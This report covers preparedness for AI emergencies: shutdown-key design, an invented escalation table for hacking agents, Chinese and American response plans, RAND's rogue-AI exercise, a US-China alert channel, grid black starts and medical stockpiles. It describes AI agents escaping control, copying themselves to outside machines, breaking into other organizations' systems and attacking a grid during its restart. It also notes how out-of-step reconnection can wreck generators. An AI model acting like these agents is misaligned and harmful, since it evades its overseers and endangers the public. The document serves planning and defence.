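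Splitting the authority among several officials also helps. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of stealing any one official's key, and each official has a 90 percent chance of being reachable within minutes. With a single key, the risk of a forged order is 1 percent and the chance of a prompt order is 90 percent. If any two of three officials can issue the order, the risk of forgery falls to about 0.03 percent and the chance of a prompt order rises to about 97 percent. Both improvements depend on the failures being independent. If all three keys were on the same government network, one intruder could steal them all.

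The objection is strongest against controls inside the chips. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data center chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop without it. Blocking the message therefore would not keep a chip running. But an attacker who stopped the messages at their source for just over a minute could halt every chip that relied on them, and so could a power failure at the sender's office.

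If the chips needed a message only once a day, engineers could fix most failures before anything stopped, but a shutdown could then take up to a day. Separate senders for different regions would limit the damage from any one failure but would add more keys to protect. Barnett and colleagues put controls built into chips in their lowest category of readiness, so governments still have time to weigh these choices.

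## Who has written and rehearsed a plan for an AI emergency?

A response plan should prevent delays like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, when staff misjudged the early alerts. It sets in advance how serious each warning sign is, who decides how to respond, whom they must call and how long they have.

The plan below is invented, but it shows how these parts could fit together for a developer that tests hacking agents.

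| Level | Warning sign | Who decides | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One agent breaks a rule of its test | Engineer on duty | Engineer stops the agent and saves its logs | 1 hour |
| 2 | Agents gain access, or contact with each other, that the test forbids | Head of security | Staff stop the whole test | 30 minutes |
| 3 | An agent enters another organization's computers | Executive on call | Staff stop every copy of the model and warn the victim and the government | 30 minutes |
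| 4 | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control | Government official on duty | Official orders cloud companies to shut the model down and alerts other governments | 1 hour |

Under this plan, if agents exchange messages in a test designed to keep them apart, that is a level 2 incident whatever the messages contain, so the engineer on duty doesn't have to interpret them. But the plan covers only signs that its writers thought of. Its thresholds also need to be set carefully, because a head of security who is woken by level 2 alerts every night will soon stop taking them seriously.

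Some rules already tie reporting deadlines to the level of harm, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* compares several of them. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. California allows 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and from January 2027 New York will allow 72 hours for safety incidents. These rules don't specify what officials do after they receive a report.

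### China's four phases

China has added AI to its existing emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued a guide to emergencies in generative AI services. The guide uses the four phases of the Emergency Response Law, from prevention to reconstruction. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

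Chinese AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which first appeared in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes extending them to catastrophes. Developers would announce which dangerous abilities they will test for, which results would cross each threshold, and how they will respond. They would repeat the tests at set intervals. At a moderate threshold a developer might filter the model's answers more strictly, and at a higher one it would withhold the model from the public.

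Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, calls such promises "if-then commitments". People who disagree about whether a catastrophe is near can still agree on what should follow if a test shows a dangerous ability. A voluntary framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI already works roughly this way, with "yellow lines" that call for more oversight and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development or release.

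The proposal mostly concerns the first two phases, prevention and early warning. The paper compares its approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Its list of response measures is shorter and more familiar: suspending access to the model, having cloud companies cut off its hardware, reporting to regulators, and calling in outside experts vetted beforehand. Afterwards, investigators would look for failures without assigning blame, and staff would rehearse past near-misses.

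A capability threshold shows what a model could do, not that it has started doing it. OpenAI already knew its agents could hack, since it was testing that ability in July. A plan based only on capability tests would have missed the emergency, so developers also need incident levels like TC260's.

Voluntary promises are also easy to break. Twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks, and eight, including all three Chinese signatories, have not done so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. This is a good reason for Chinese regulators to make the policies compulsory, as the paper recommends.

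China's regulators had a small real test in early 2026, when companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand its users and delete their emails or important business data. Regulators moved quickly to restrict it in government agencies and state-owned companies. This was much easier than containing an AI system that resists, because the state was telling its own organizations not to use a piece of software.

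### Early American plans

American planning for AI emergencies began with ordinary cyberattacks and moved toward loss of control. In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues published *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of federal readiness. That June, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with private companies. More than 50 experts spent four hours talking through an imaginary security incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. The agency used the exercise to develop a playbook for sharing information about such incidents.

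In 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND set out how to detect, escalate and contain a loss of control. Agreeing on a trigger is hard partly because "loss of control" can mean anything from a disobedient assistant to a global disaster. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. They also recommend limiting where a system works, what resources it can reach and what it is permitted to do. A company can set those limits without first establishing the system's goals.

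Planners also need realistic scenarios. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method from safety engineering in which analysts work out how each control over a system could fail. AI companies could share the resulting scenarios with governments, which could base response plans and exercises on them. This seems more useful than asking officials to invent scenarios, since the companies know how their controls work.

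### The robot insurgency exercise

RAND has also rehearsed a loss of control with people who might have to manage one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, starting in spring 2025, of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Each game lasted two hours and required no preparation.

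In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents did not communicate or reveal any motive.

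The players first got stuck on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to head off Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. They could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its cooperation at the same time. Some measures made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

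They also wanted to switch off vulnerable equipment but didn't know what to unplug, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They doubted the government could carry out a wide shutdown. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet links needed to coordinate any of this.

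Two groups could not agree on what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots, while others feared civilians would wreck machines needed for the recovery. Players across the games asked for a ready plan for targeted shutdowns, rules for fighting an AI system, backup communications and a private channel to Beijing. They said the United States had not thought through such a plan or built the means to carry it out.

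### What the exercises leave untested

These games are decent evidence that senior people would struggle to coordinate, because the same problems came up with different players. They are much weaker evidence about what would help. The players asked for a shutdown plan, but nobody tested whether they did better with one. Smith and colleagues suggest testing this kind of help in later runs by giving players draft playbooks or a way to identify the attacker quickly.

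Even that would only test whether a plan helps people decide. The AI in Robot Insurgency followed a script, so it couldn't adapt to the players' countermeasures. Players also didn't have to reach a real cloud company at night, whereas utility staff in GridEx, the power industry's regular exercise, at least practice their own procedures. A better test would have engineers shut down real copies of a model without warning while a skilled opponent tried to keep one running. Some proposed shutdown laws would require drills, though not necessarily with an opponent.

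RAND had run 52 games across nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, one of the researchers on the series. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover ten more specialized exercises on AI-designed viruses, with 119 participants, in *Infinite Potential*. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" describes seven games about a Chinese campaign to exploit American anger over AI, in which players again took too long to identify who was responsible. State and local officials might also face the first attacks without clear communication with federal agencies. The recurring trouble with attribution is probably real, since Hugging Face had it too, but all these games share a designer and a format that may steer players toward the same conclusions.

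The one comparable exercise reported in 2026 involved a human enemy. In July, members and staff of two House committees, including the Homeland Security Committee, took part in a simulated Taiwan crisis. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reports that in the scenario, suspected Chinese hackers used AI to attack American ports, railways and airports. The players had to decide which networks to defend first and how to work with the private companies that run them. The exercise was useful practice for a cyberattack, but an escaped AI would raise different questions, such as how to find its copies.

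AI companies hold their own exercises. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were preparing for a disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of the article, describes planning focused mainly on the political backlash and on educating Congress. OpenAI said it works through a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Outsiders can't tell from this reporting whether the companies also practice containing a model, which would shorten the response.

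### A line between Washington and Beijing

The private channel that RAND's players wanted now exists, at least as an agreement. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, 2026. He left chip export controls out of the proposal. According to *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* (Tom's Hardware), either country could use the system to warn the other about a rogue AI anywhere in the world, or to explain that one of its own autonomous systems had done something that looked like an attack.

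Presidents Trump and Xi approved the idea that week in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe a "bilateral communication channel" in almost the same words and promise further talks in or by November. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* noted at the time that neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. As of November 17, public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

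Experts differ on what would trigger a notification between the US and China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests notifying the other side when an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

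Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The channel's speed would depend on how quickly they report. Under the House bill's 15-day reporting deadline, Washington might have nothing to tell Beijing until two weeks after an American company discovered the problem.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had expected the meeting to advance the dialogue and the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. Afterwards, Bessent announced that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military action. But VOA's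 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says that no written statement included this, and his reported remarks did not explain how the incident channel would work.

If the channel works, it may help most in the situation that trapped RAND's players. Beijing could say within minutes that it was not behind an attack. American officials would still have to decide whether to believe it, and they might want logs or details of the model that China would rather keep secret. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how the two sides protect such information. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test messages would help build that habit and show whether anyone answers at night.

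The channel covers only the United States and China. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal there, and the Australian government would not have received a warning through this channel.

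## Can a power grid be restarted after a total shutdown?

Emergency planners may have to restore electricity after an attacker cuts it, or after officials cut it to keep an AI system from spreading. Grid operators have a procedure for this, called black start. They used it after the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in April 2025, and restored nearly all of Spain's demand in under 19 hours, even though several local restarts failed. But no operator has yet had to restart a whole grid with an intruder still inside its control systems. If an attack destroyed large transformers, repairs could take years.

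### How a black start works

A coal or gas plant needs electricity for its pumps, fans, fuel supply and control computers before it can produce any, and most generators also need a current to create their magnetic field. That electricity normally comes from the grid, so most plants can't restart on their own after a total blackout. FERC, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, contrasts them with "blackstart" units, which can start without the grid. Many of these are hydroelectric, because a battery or small diesel engine can open the gates and the water then turns the turbine. Others are gas turbines with a diesel starter. Most wind and solar farms can't serve as blackstart units because their electronics synchronize with a grid that is already running.

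A restart usually goes like this:

1. Operators open switches across the dead network to divide it into sections. Otherwise the first generator would have to supply a whole region at once.
2. Staff start a black-start unit.
3. Operators connect it, one line and one substation at a time, to a larger plant. This route is called a cranking path, and it carries the power for the larger plant's pumps and fans.
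4. As more generators start, operators reconnect customers in small blocks. The result is an island, a small working grid with nothing around it.
5. Operators join the islands together.

Reconnecting customers is delicate because a grid stores almost no electricity. If customers draw more than the generators supply, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down. In Europe they normally keep the grid at 50 hertz (cycles per second). The frequency initially falls at this rate:

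hertz lost per second = (50 × shortfall) ÷ (2 × H × generating capacity)

H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could cover their full output, often between two and six. If operators connect 10 megawatts of customers to an island with 100 megawatts of generators and an H of 3, the frequency starts falling by 0.83 hertz per second. Unless the turbines responded first, it would fall from 50 to 49 hertz within 1.2 seconds, and at 49 hertz Spain's automatic system starts to disconnect customers. On a grid with 40,000 megawatts of generators and the same H, connecting those 10 megawatts would take eight minutes to cause the same drop.

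Customers may also draw more power than they did before the blackout, because refrigerators and heaters all switch on together. Connecting too few customers leaves long lines carrying little power, which pushes the voltage too high.

To join two islands, operators must match their frequency and voltage, then close the switch when the two currents rise and fall together. A mistake can wreck machinery. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator by sending commands that disconnected it and then reconnected it out of step. An attacker with access to the right switches could do the same.

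### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost power. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators conducted the official investigation, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. ENTSO-E is the association of European grid operators, so the industry was partly investigating itself, but both chairmen came from operators that the blackout had not affected.

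ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found no single cause for the blackout. Generators in Spain disconnected because the voltage was too high, which raised the voltage further and made other generators disconnect. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of power rather than for a surge in voltage.

Most of the early times in the table come from the inquiry report that the Spanish government (2025) published in June.

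| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:44 p.m. | Power arrives from France at Hernani, in the Basque Country |
| 1:04 p.m. | Power arrives from Morocco in the south |
| 1:07 p.m. | The first Spanish customers, 31 megawatts' worth, get power back |
| 2:34 p.m. | The Moroccan supply drops out, and operators have to restart the southern island |
| 3:14 p.m. | The first thermal power plant rejoins the grid |
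| 3:30 p.m. | Eight islands are running in Spain |
| 5:49–7:53 p.m. | Operators join Spain's main islands |
| 6:36 p.m. | A line from Spain reconnects Portugal to the European grid |
| Late evening | About half of Spanish demand is back |
| 12:22 a.m. | Portugal's transmission grid is fully back |
| 4:00 a.m. | Spain's transmission grid is fully back |
| 7:00 a.m. | 99.95 percent of Spanish demand is back |

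The count of eight islands is from Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), and the last two times match those from the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

Spain's restart went well, but it had help from its neighbors. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes two strategies. Spain began with power from France and Morocco and then added its own black-start plants, while Portugal began with two black-start plants and got help from Spain later. If an attack had also taken down the French and Moroccan grids, Spain would have depended much more on its own units, which performed poorly. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* lists failed local restarts in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Operators had to bring power into all of them from neighboring areas.

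Some black-start units were hard to start. Some islands became unstable because operators couldn't control the solar and wind power inside them or see how much there was. Telephone links also failed at power plants and local distribution companies, although the national operators' systems kept working. The panel made voluntary recommendations for realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years, and for at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't depend on public networks.

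### Texas, February 2021

Texas was probably lucky not to need a black start in 2021. During a severe freeze, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of the state grid's record winter demand, was out of service for more than two days, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the grid.) Operators in Texas and neighboring regions cut off more than 23,400 megawatts of customer demand to prevent a total blackout, according to FERC and NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). The cuts in Texas lasted almost three days.

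According to a presentation hosted by Texas RE (2024), the regional body that oversees reliability, 82 percent of the region's black-start and "next-start" units were unavailable at some point during the storm, though not necessarily all at once. Next-start units are the plants at the other end of the cranking path. The figure is alarming because the cold that threatened to cause the blackout had also disabled much of the equipment for recovering from it. Planners who had assumed that the units would fail independently would have been far too optimistic.

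The investigators asked for a closer study, which FERC and NERC published as *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023). Nine electricity and gas companies took part voluntarily. The gas companies matter because a gas turbine that can start without power from the grid still needs fuel, and some of the equipment that pumps gas runs on electricity. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) extended the work to the two grids that serve most of the rest of the country.

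### Rehearsing with GridEx

NERC's security center has held GridEx, North America's largest grid security exercise, every other year since November 2011. Utilities take part from their own sites and use their own emergency plans to respond to a simulated attack. Executives and officials hold a separate discussion.

In November 2023, more than 15,000 people from about 250 organizations spent two days working out how to restore the grid after a simulated severe cyber and physical attack, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. Participating executives recommended finding ways to keep voice and data links working, planning for long disruptions of energy markets, and improving coordination between industry and governments, according to Daily Energy Insider. The Iberian blackout a year and a half later confirmed the need to keep voice and data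 links working.

The November 2025 exercise simulated a coordinated attack by a hostile state. The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). More than 370 organizations took part, 48 percent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). SecurityWeek attributes the increase partly to new ways of participating, and the 2017 exercise had already drawn more than 400 organizations, according to Utility Dive. NERC's March 2, 2026 report on the 2025 exercise makes recommendations to utilities, governments and other infrastructure industries.

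GridEx is valuable practice for the people who would make the decisions, but it doesn't cut any real power. A utility could therefore do well in it even if its black-start unit wouldn't start.

### Restarting with the attacker still inside

RADICS came closer to a real test. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, set up the program in 2016 to make black start possible during a cyberattack, according to the Information Trust Institute's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online*. The program aimed to restore service within seven days of a major attack.

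DARPA ran exercises on Plum Island, a federal research site off Long Island, where it could separate part of the local grid from the mainland. In the scenario for the November 2018 exercise, described in Defense One (2018), the country had been without power for weeks. The players had to bring power from a utility that was still running, one substation at a time, to a site that had lost it. They worked with live 13.2-kilovolt equipment and also had to synchronize two mock utilities.

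The organizers kept attacking while the players worked. Newman (2018) reports that one cyberattack switched off all seven low-voltage substations at once, so the players had to start over. Walter Weiss, who ran the program, said the aim was to find the tools' limits, according to E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test*.

A simple calculation shows how much such setbacks can delay a restart. Suppose a crew needs an hour to energize each of seven substations, and must start over whenever an attacker knocks out the whole path. Without attacks, the job takes seven hours. If *p* is the chance that an hour passes without a successful attack, the average time is (1/*p*⁷ − 1) ÷ (1 − *p*) hours.

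| Chance of a successful attack each hour | Average time if each attack undoes everything | Average time if each attack undoes only the current step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11 hours | 8 hours |
| 30 percent | 37 hours | 10 hours |
| 50 percent | 254 hours | 14 hours |

At 50 percent the crew would need more than ten days and miss DARPA's goal. But if it could isolate each finished substation from the attacker, the average time would drop to 14 hours. Isolation therefore helps much more than working faster, as long as the crew knows which substations are clean.

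After a cyberattack, it is hard to know which parts of the grid have power, because an intruder can falsify readings. Weiss told DARPA (2021) that a cyberattack can "make the grid not tell you the truth". If the control room's screens show power at a dead substation, nobody will go to restore it. RADICS therefore developed tools for checking the grid's actual state. According to T&D World, an association of rural electric cooperatives tested a system on Plum Island that combines sensors with network monitoring and keeps working when the grid and its normal communications are down.

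Staff can also bypass the computers and operate switches by hand. After hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, utilities sent workers to the substations to do this and restored power within about six hours. That outage was local, and the rest of the grid was still running. T&D World notes that nobody has attempted a restart across several utilities after a cyberattack, without power, phones or the internet. Manual operation also requires enough trained people and switches that still work by hand.

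### The emergency power for the grid

The US government can give orders during such a restart under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order emergency measures (Department of Energy, 2018). The president can declare an emergency over a physical attack, cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse or solar storm, or the imminent danger of one. An order can go to NERC, its regional bodies, or any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure. It expires after 15 days unless the government renews it.

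The process could be quick on paper. A council inside the department normally advises the secretary, but Utility Dive reports that the secretary may act without it if time is short. No president appears to have declared a grid security emergency, so nobody knows how fast it would be in practice.

Section 215A would apply fairly well to an AI system that was attacking the grid. A company that had lost control of its agents might argue that a cyberattack must be a "malicious act" and that nobody had acted maliciously, though a court would probably be slow to accept that during a blackout. The more important limit is that the secretary can order measures only to protect or restore the grid's reliability. The secretary could plausibly order a utility to disconnect a data center if the model inside was attacking power plants, but would have a much weaker case if it was attacking banks.

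An older power, section 202(c), needs no presidential declaration. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes it as broad enough to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. The department's most controversial use of it was in 2025, to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open. State and federal regulators had already decided that the plant wasn't needed, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, and the order is now in litigation.

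### Transformers

In Spain and Portugal, the equipment was mostly intact and operators only had to reconnect it. If transformers are destroyed, an order from the energy secretary can't replace them. Transformers raise or lower the voltage between power plants, long-distance lines and cities, and the largest can weigh hundreds of tons. Manufacturers design these large ones for a particular site, so one utility's spare may not fit another's substation.

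Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* reports that in 2010 a large transformer took 5 to 16 months to arrive, depending on the maker. The average wait for transformers was about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, with a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large ones. The same figures appear in *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), by NIAC, a federal advisory council. At the top of that range, a utility that ordered a replacement on the day of an attack would wait about four years for it. A government could presumably move emergency orders to the front of the line, but the factory would still have to build the transformer.

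New AI data centers also need transformers. ColoradoBiz reports that waits for some high-voltage models have grown from about a year in 2020 and 2021 to several years, and that the rapid construction of AI infrastructure is making the shortage worse.

Losing many transformers at once could keep a country dark for years. If only a few were lost, operators could route power around them or give each district electricity for part of the day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America's Grid* proposes a modest federal stockpile of standardized transformers, more interchangeable designs and more domestic factories. Standardization seems the most important, since custom spares would fit only a few substations. American utilities have already agreed to sell each other spares after a terrorist attack. An attack by an AI system might not qualify,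 and it would be easy to settle that now.

### What this is worth in an AI emergency

Officials would need a black start if they had to shut down a whole region, but not if they only cut the power to one data center. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will accept a drastic measure more readily if they trust the recovery, and this applies most directly to a regional shutdown. Power was restored in less than a day after the Iberian blackout, but that blackout happened on a mild spring afternoon, the equipment was undamaged, and neighboring countries helped.

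A planned shutdown should be easier to recover from than a collapse. Operators could warn hospitals, put crews at the substations and check the black-start units beforehand, and they could keep a few small, isolated sections of the grid running throughout. They would also decide who got power back first. Since they reconnect customers in blocks, they could leave a suspect data center disconnected until inspectors had cleared it, provided someone also turned off its backup generators.

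Being able to restart the grid quickly also limits what a hostile AI system could achieve by causing a blackout. Many hospitals and telephone exchanges have batteries or generators that can run them for a day or more. A blackout that ends within that time is expensive and kills some people, while one that lasts for weeks also stops water, food deliveries and medical care. A threat to black out a country would be less persuasive if its government had good reason to expect to restore power by the next day.

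The Plum Island exercises suggest that restarting a grid would be much harder if an AI system stayed in the control network and attacked each separately powered section as it came online. Utilities would need switches that people can work by hand, radios that don't depend on public networks, and printed restoration plans. They would also need to be able to carry out those plans without AI tools, which a shutdown order might have taken offline or the AI system might have compromised.

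## Do stockpiles and standby factories still work when they are needed?

The United States already owns many of the supplies it would hand out after an AI-assisted biological attack, because it bought them for other emergencies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps them in the Strategic National Stockpile, in warehouses at undisclosed locations. The stockpile's record is mixed. In 2020 it had enough smallpox vaccine for the whole country, but it ran out of masks for the states within about six weeks.

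### What governments have in storage

Some supplies can arrive much faster than others. *The Strategic National Stockpile* (Gottron and Wyatt, 2023) reports that more than 1,340 sites around the country hold antidotes to nerve agents, because victims need them within minutes. Ready-packed loads of general medical supplies can reach any part of the country within 12 hours of a decision to send them, but make up less than 5 percent of the stockpile. Supplies that manufacturers hold for the government take 24 to 36 hours. Congress gave the stockpile $965 million in 2023, up from $51 million in 1999. It gave another $820 million to Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines that have no ordinary market.

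Stored vaccines might not work against a new virus designed with the help of an AI model. An N95 respirator, a fitted mask that filters out most airborne particles, helps against almost any airborne germ. Respirators are therefore probably the best thing to store against an unpredictable attack, but a country needs an enormous number of them. *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain* (Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues) cites an estimate that American health workers would use 1.7 to 3.5 billion N95s in a severe flu pandemic. Normal US production was about 1.5 billion a year.

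For cyberattacks, governments mostly need skilled people on call. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve consists of security companies that have agreed in advance to help with major incidents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it with €36 million over three years and can send help to member states, EU institutions and some associated countries. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, the companies can spend any time not needed for incidents on prevention work. MLex's *Enisa takes charge of EU Cybersecurity Reserve, receives EUR36 million funding* (2025) reported that the reserve was due to start work by late 2025. Ukraine gained access in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Ukraine can now tap EU cyber support during major attacks* (2026).

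The budget is €12 million a year. If an expert costs €1,500 a day, which is only a guess, that pays for 8,000 days of work, or about 270 people for a month. This would be a real help to one country whose hospitals were offline, but there would be too few experts if AI agents attacked all over Europe at once, because the companies' private customers would need them too. No country appears to have publicly reported using the reserve, so it is hard to say how quickly the experts would arrive.

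### The masks that nobody replaced

The US Strategic National Stockpile bought 104 million N95s and 52 million simpler masks in 2006, according to Patel and colleagues. It sent out three-quarters of the N95s during the 2009 flu pandemic, and HHS never replaced most of them. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) reports that the stockpile shipped about 12 million N95s to the states in March 2020, nearly all it had.

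Officials had reasons for this. The stockpile's annual funding fell from $596 million in 2010 to $478 million in 2013, while Project BioShield kept adding products that the stockpile had to store and eventually replace. The interagency group that advises on purchases recommended spending the money on things that nobody could buy quickly in an emergency, and relying on the market for masks.

Getting masks from somewhere else works in a local disaster, but in a pandemic hospitals everywhere order at the same time. Officials could have known this from 2009, when American orders for N95s were backed up by two to three years. In January 2020 at least seven governments, including those of China and India, restricted exports of masks or other protective gear, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Historically Unprepared* (2022).

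The reviews that might have caught the problem had lapsed. The advisory group did not meet from 2018 to 2020, and the last annual review before the pandemic covered the stock as it was in 2016. A federal exercise in August 2019 found that the country could not get enough protective gear in a flu pandemic, but HHS circulated the report in January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case.

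Replacing the masks would not have solved the shortage, because even the original 104 million would have covered only 3 to 6 percent of the need that Patel and colleagues cite. HHS describes the stockpile as a short-term buffer, which is useful only if someone uses the time to get more supplies. The stockpile's director told Senate investigators that in January he had no money for purchases. The government signed its first large contracts for protective gear on March 21, for 598 million N95s, and less than 2 percent of them arrived during May. The investigators worked for the Senate's Democratic majority and were examining the Trump administration, but anyone with the contracts could check these dates and quantities.

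The stockpile did manage to ship its supplies, sending out 90 percent of the relevant ones in three shipments between March 11 and March 24. But it divided them by population, so New Jersey got less than 5 percent of the N95s it had requested, while North Dakota, which had requested none, got more than 73,000. Officials did not decide to allocate by need until April 19, the day they shipped the last of the protective gear set aside for the states.

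HHS later rebuilt the supply. One of its officials told a Senate panel that the stockpile had 35 times as many N95s as when the pandemic began, Becker's Hospital Review reports. But N95s expire, and HICprevent's *As 2009 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals face 'sticker shock'* described hospitals that could hardly afford to replace their 2009 respirators five years later. On the same schedule, respirators bought in 2020 and 2021 would be expiring about now, unless HHS has replaced them or extended their dates. A federal list from April 2026 still showed all six of the HHS Office of Inspector General's recommendations as open, including one to rely less heavily on foreign suppliers.

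### Five months without maintenance

Ventilators go bad in storage, mostly because their batteries run down. A contract to maintain some of the stockpile's ventilators ended in late August 2019. HHS awarded the next contract to Agiliti on September 30, but by Agiliti's account the previous contractor protested within days, and the government told Agiliti to stop work. Agiliti finally got the $38 million job in late January 2020.

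The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) reported that 2,109 ventilators, about 11 percent of the total, were unavailable as a result. California also received 170 that didn't work. But HHS told CNN, in a story carried by KVIA, that 16,600 ventilators were ready and the others were in routine maintenance until the end of April. Federal officials added that some of the faults were only in external batteries. An executive at Vyaire, the previous contractor, also told the Times that the machines he heard about weren't fundamentally broken, though they probably hadn't had maintenance. The lapse therefore probably delayed many ventilators by weeks rather than ruining them, but a delay of weeks still mattered in an epidemic that doubled every few days.

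An ordinary contract dispute held up maintenance on thousands of ventilators. The government could have avoided the gap by keeping the old contractor at work until the dispute was over.

### The vaccine plant in Baltimore

The US government had paid Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland company, to keep its Baltimore plant on standby to make vaccines. In 2020 it called on the plant to make COVID-19 vaccines. In March 2021 it came out that material from AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated batches of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, as the plant was making both at the same time. Buntz (2022), in *Emergent hid quality problems from FDA, House report concludes*, puts the number of contaminated doses at 15 million.

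That was a small part of the loss. Congressional investigators found that poor quality control led to the destruction of about 240 million doses in late 2020 and early 2021. Another 90 million later failed, and about 60 million were going to expire in quarantine, according to The Hill's *Almost 400M COVID vaccine doses destroyed at Emergent BioSolutions facility*. In August 2022 the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) added 135 million doses that the plant made between August 2021 and February 2022, which brings the total to 525 million, more than one dose for every American.

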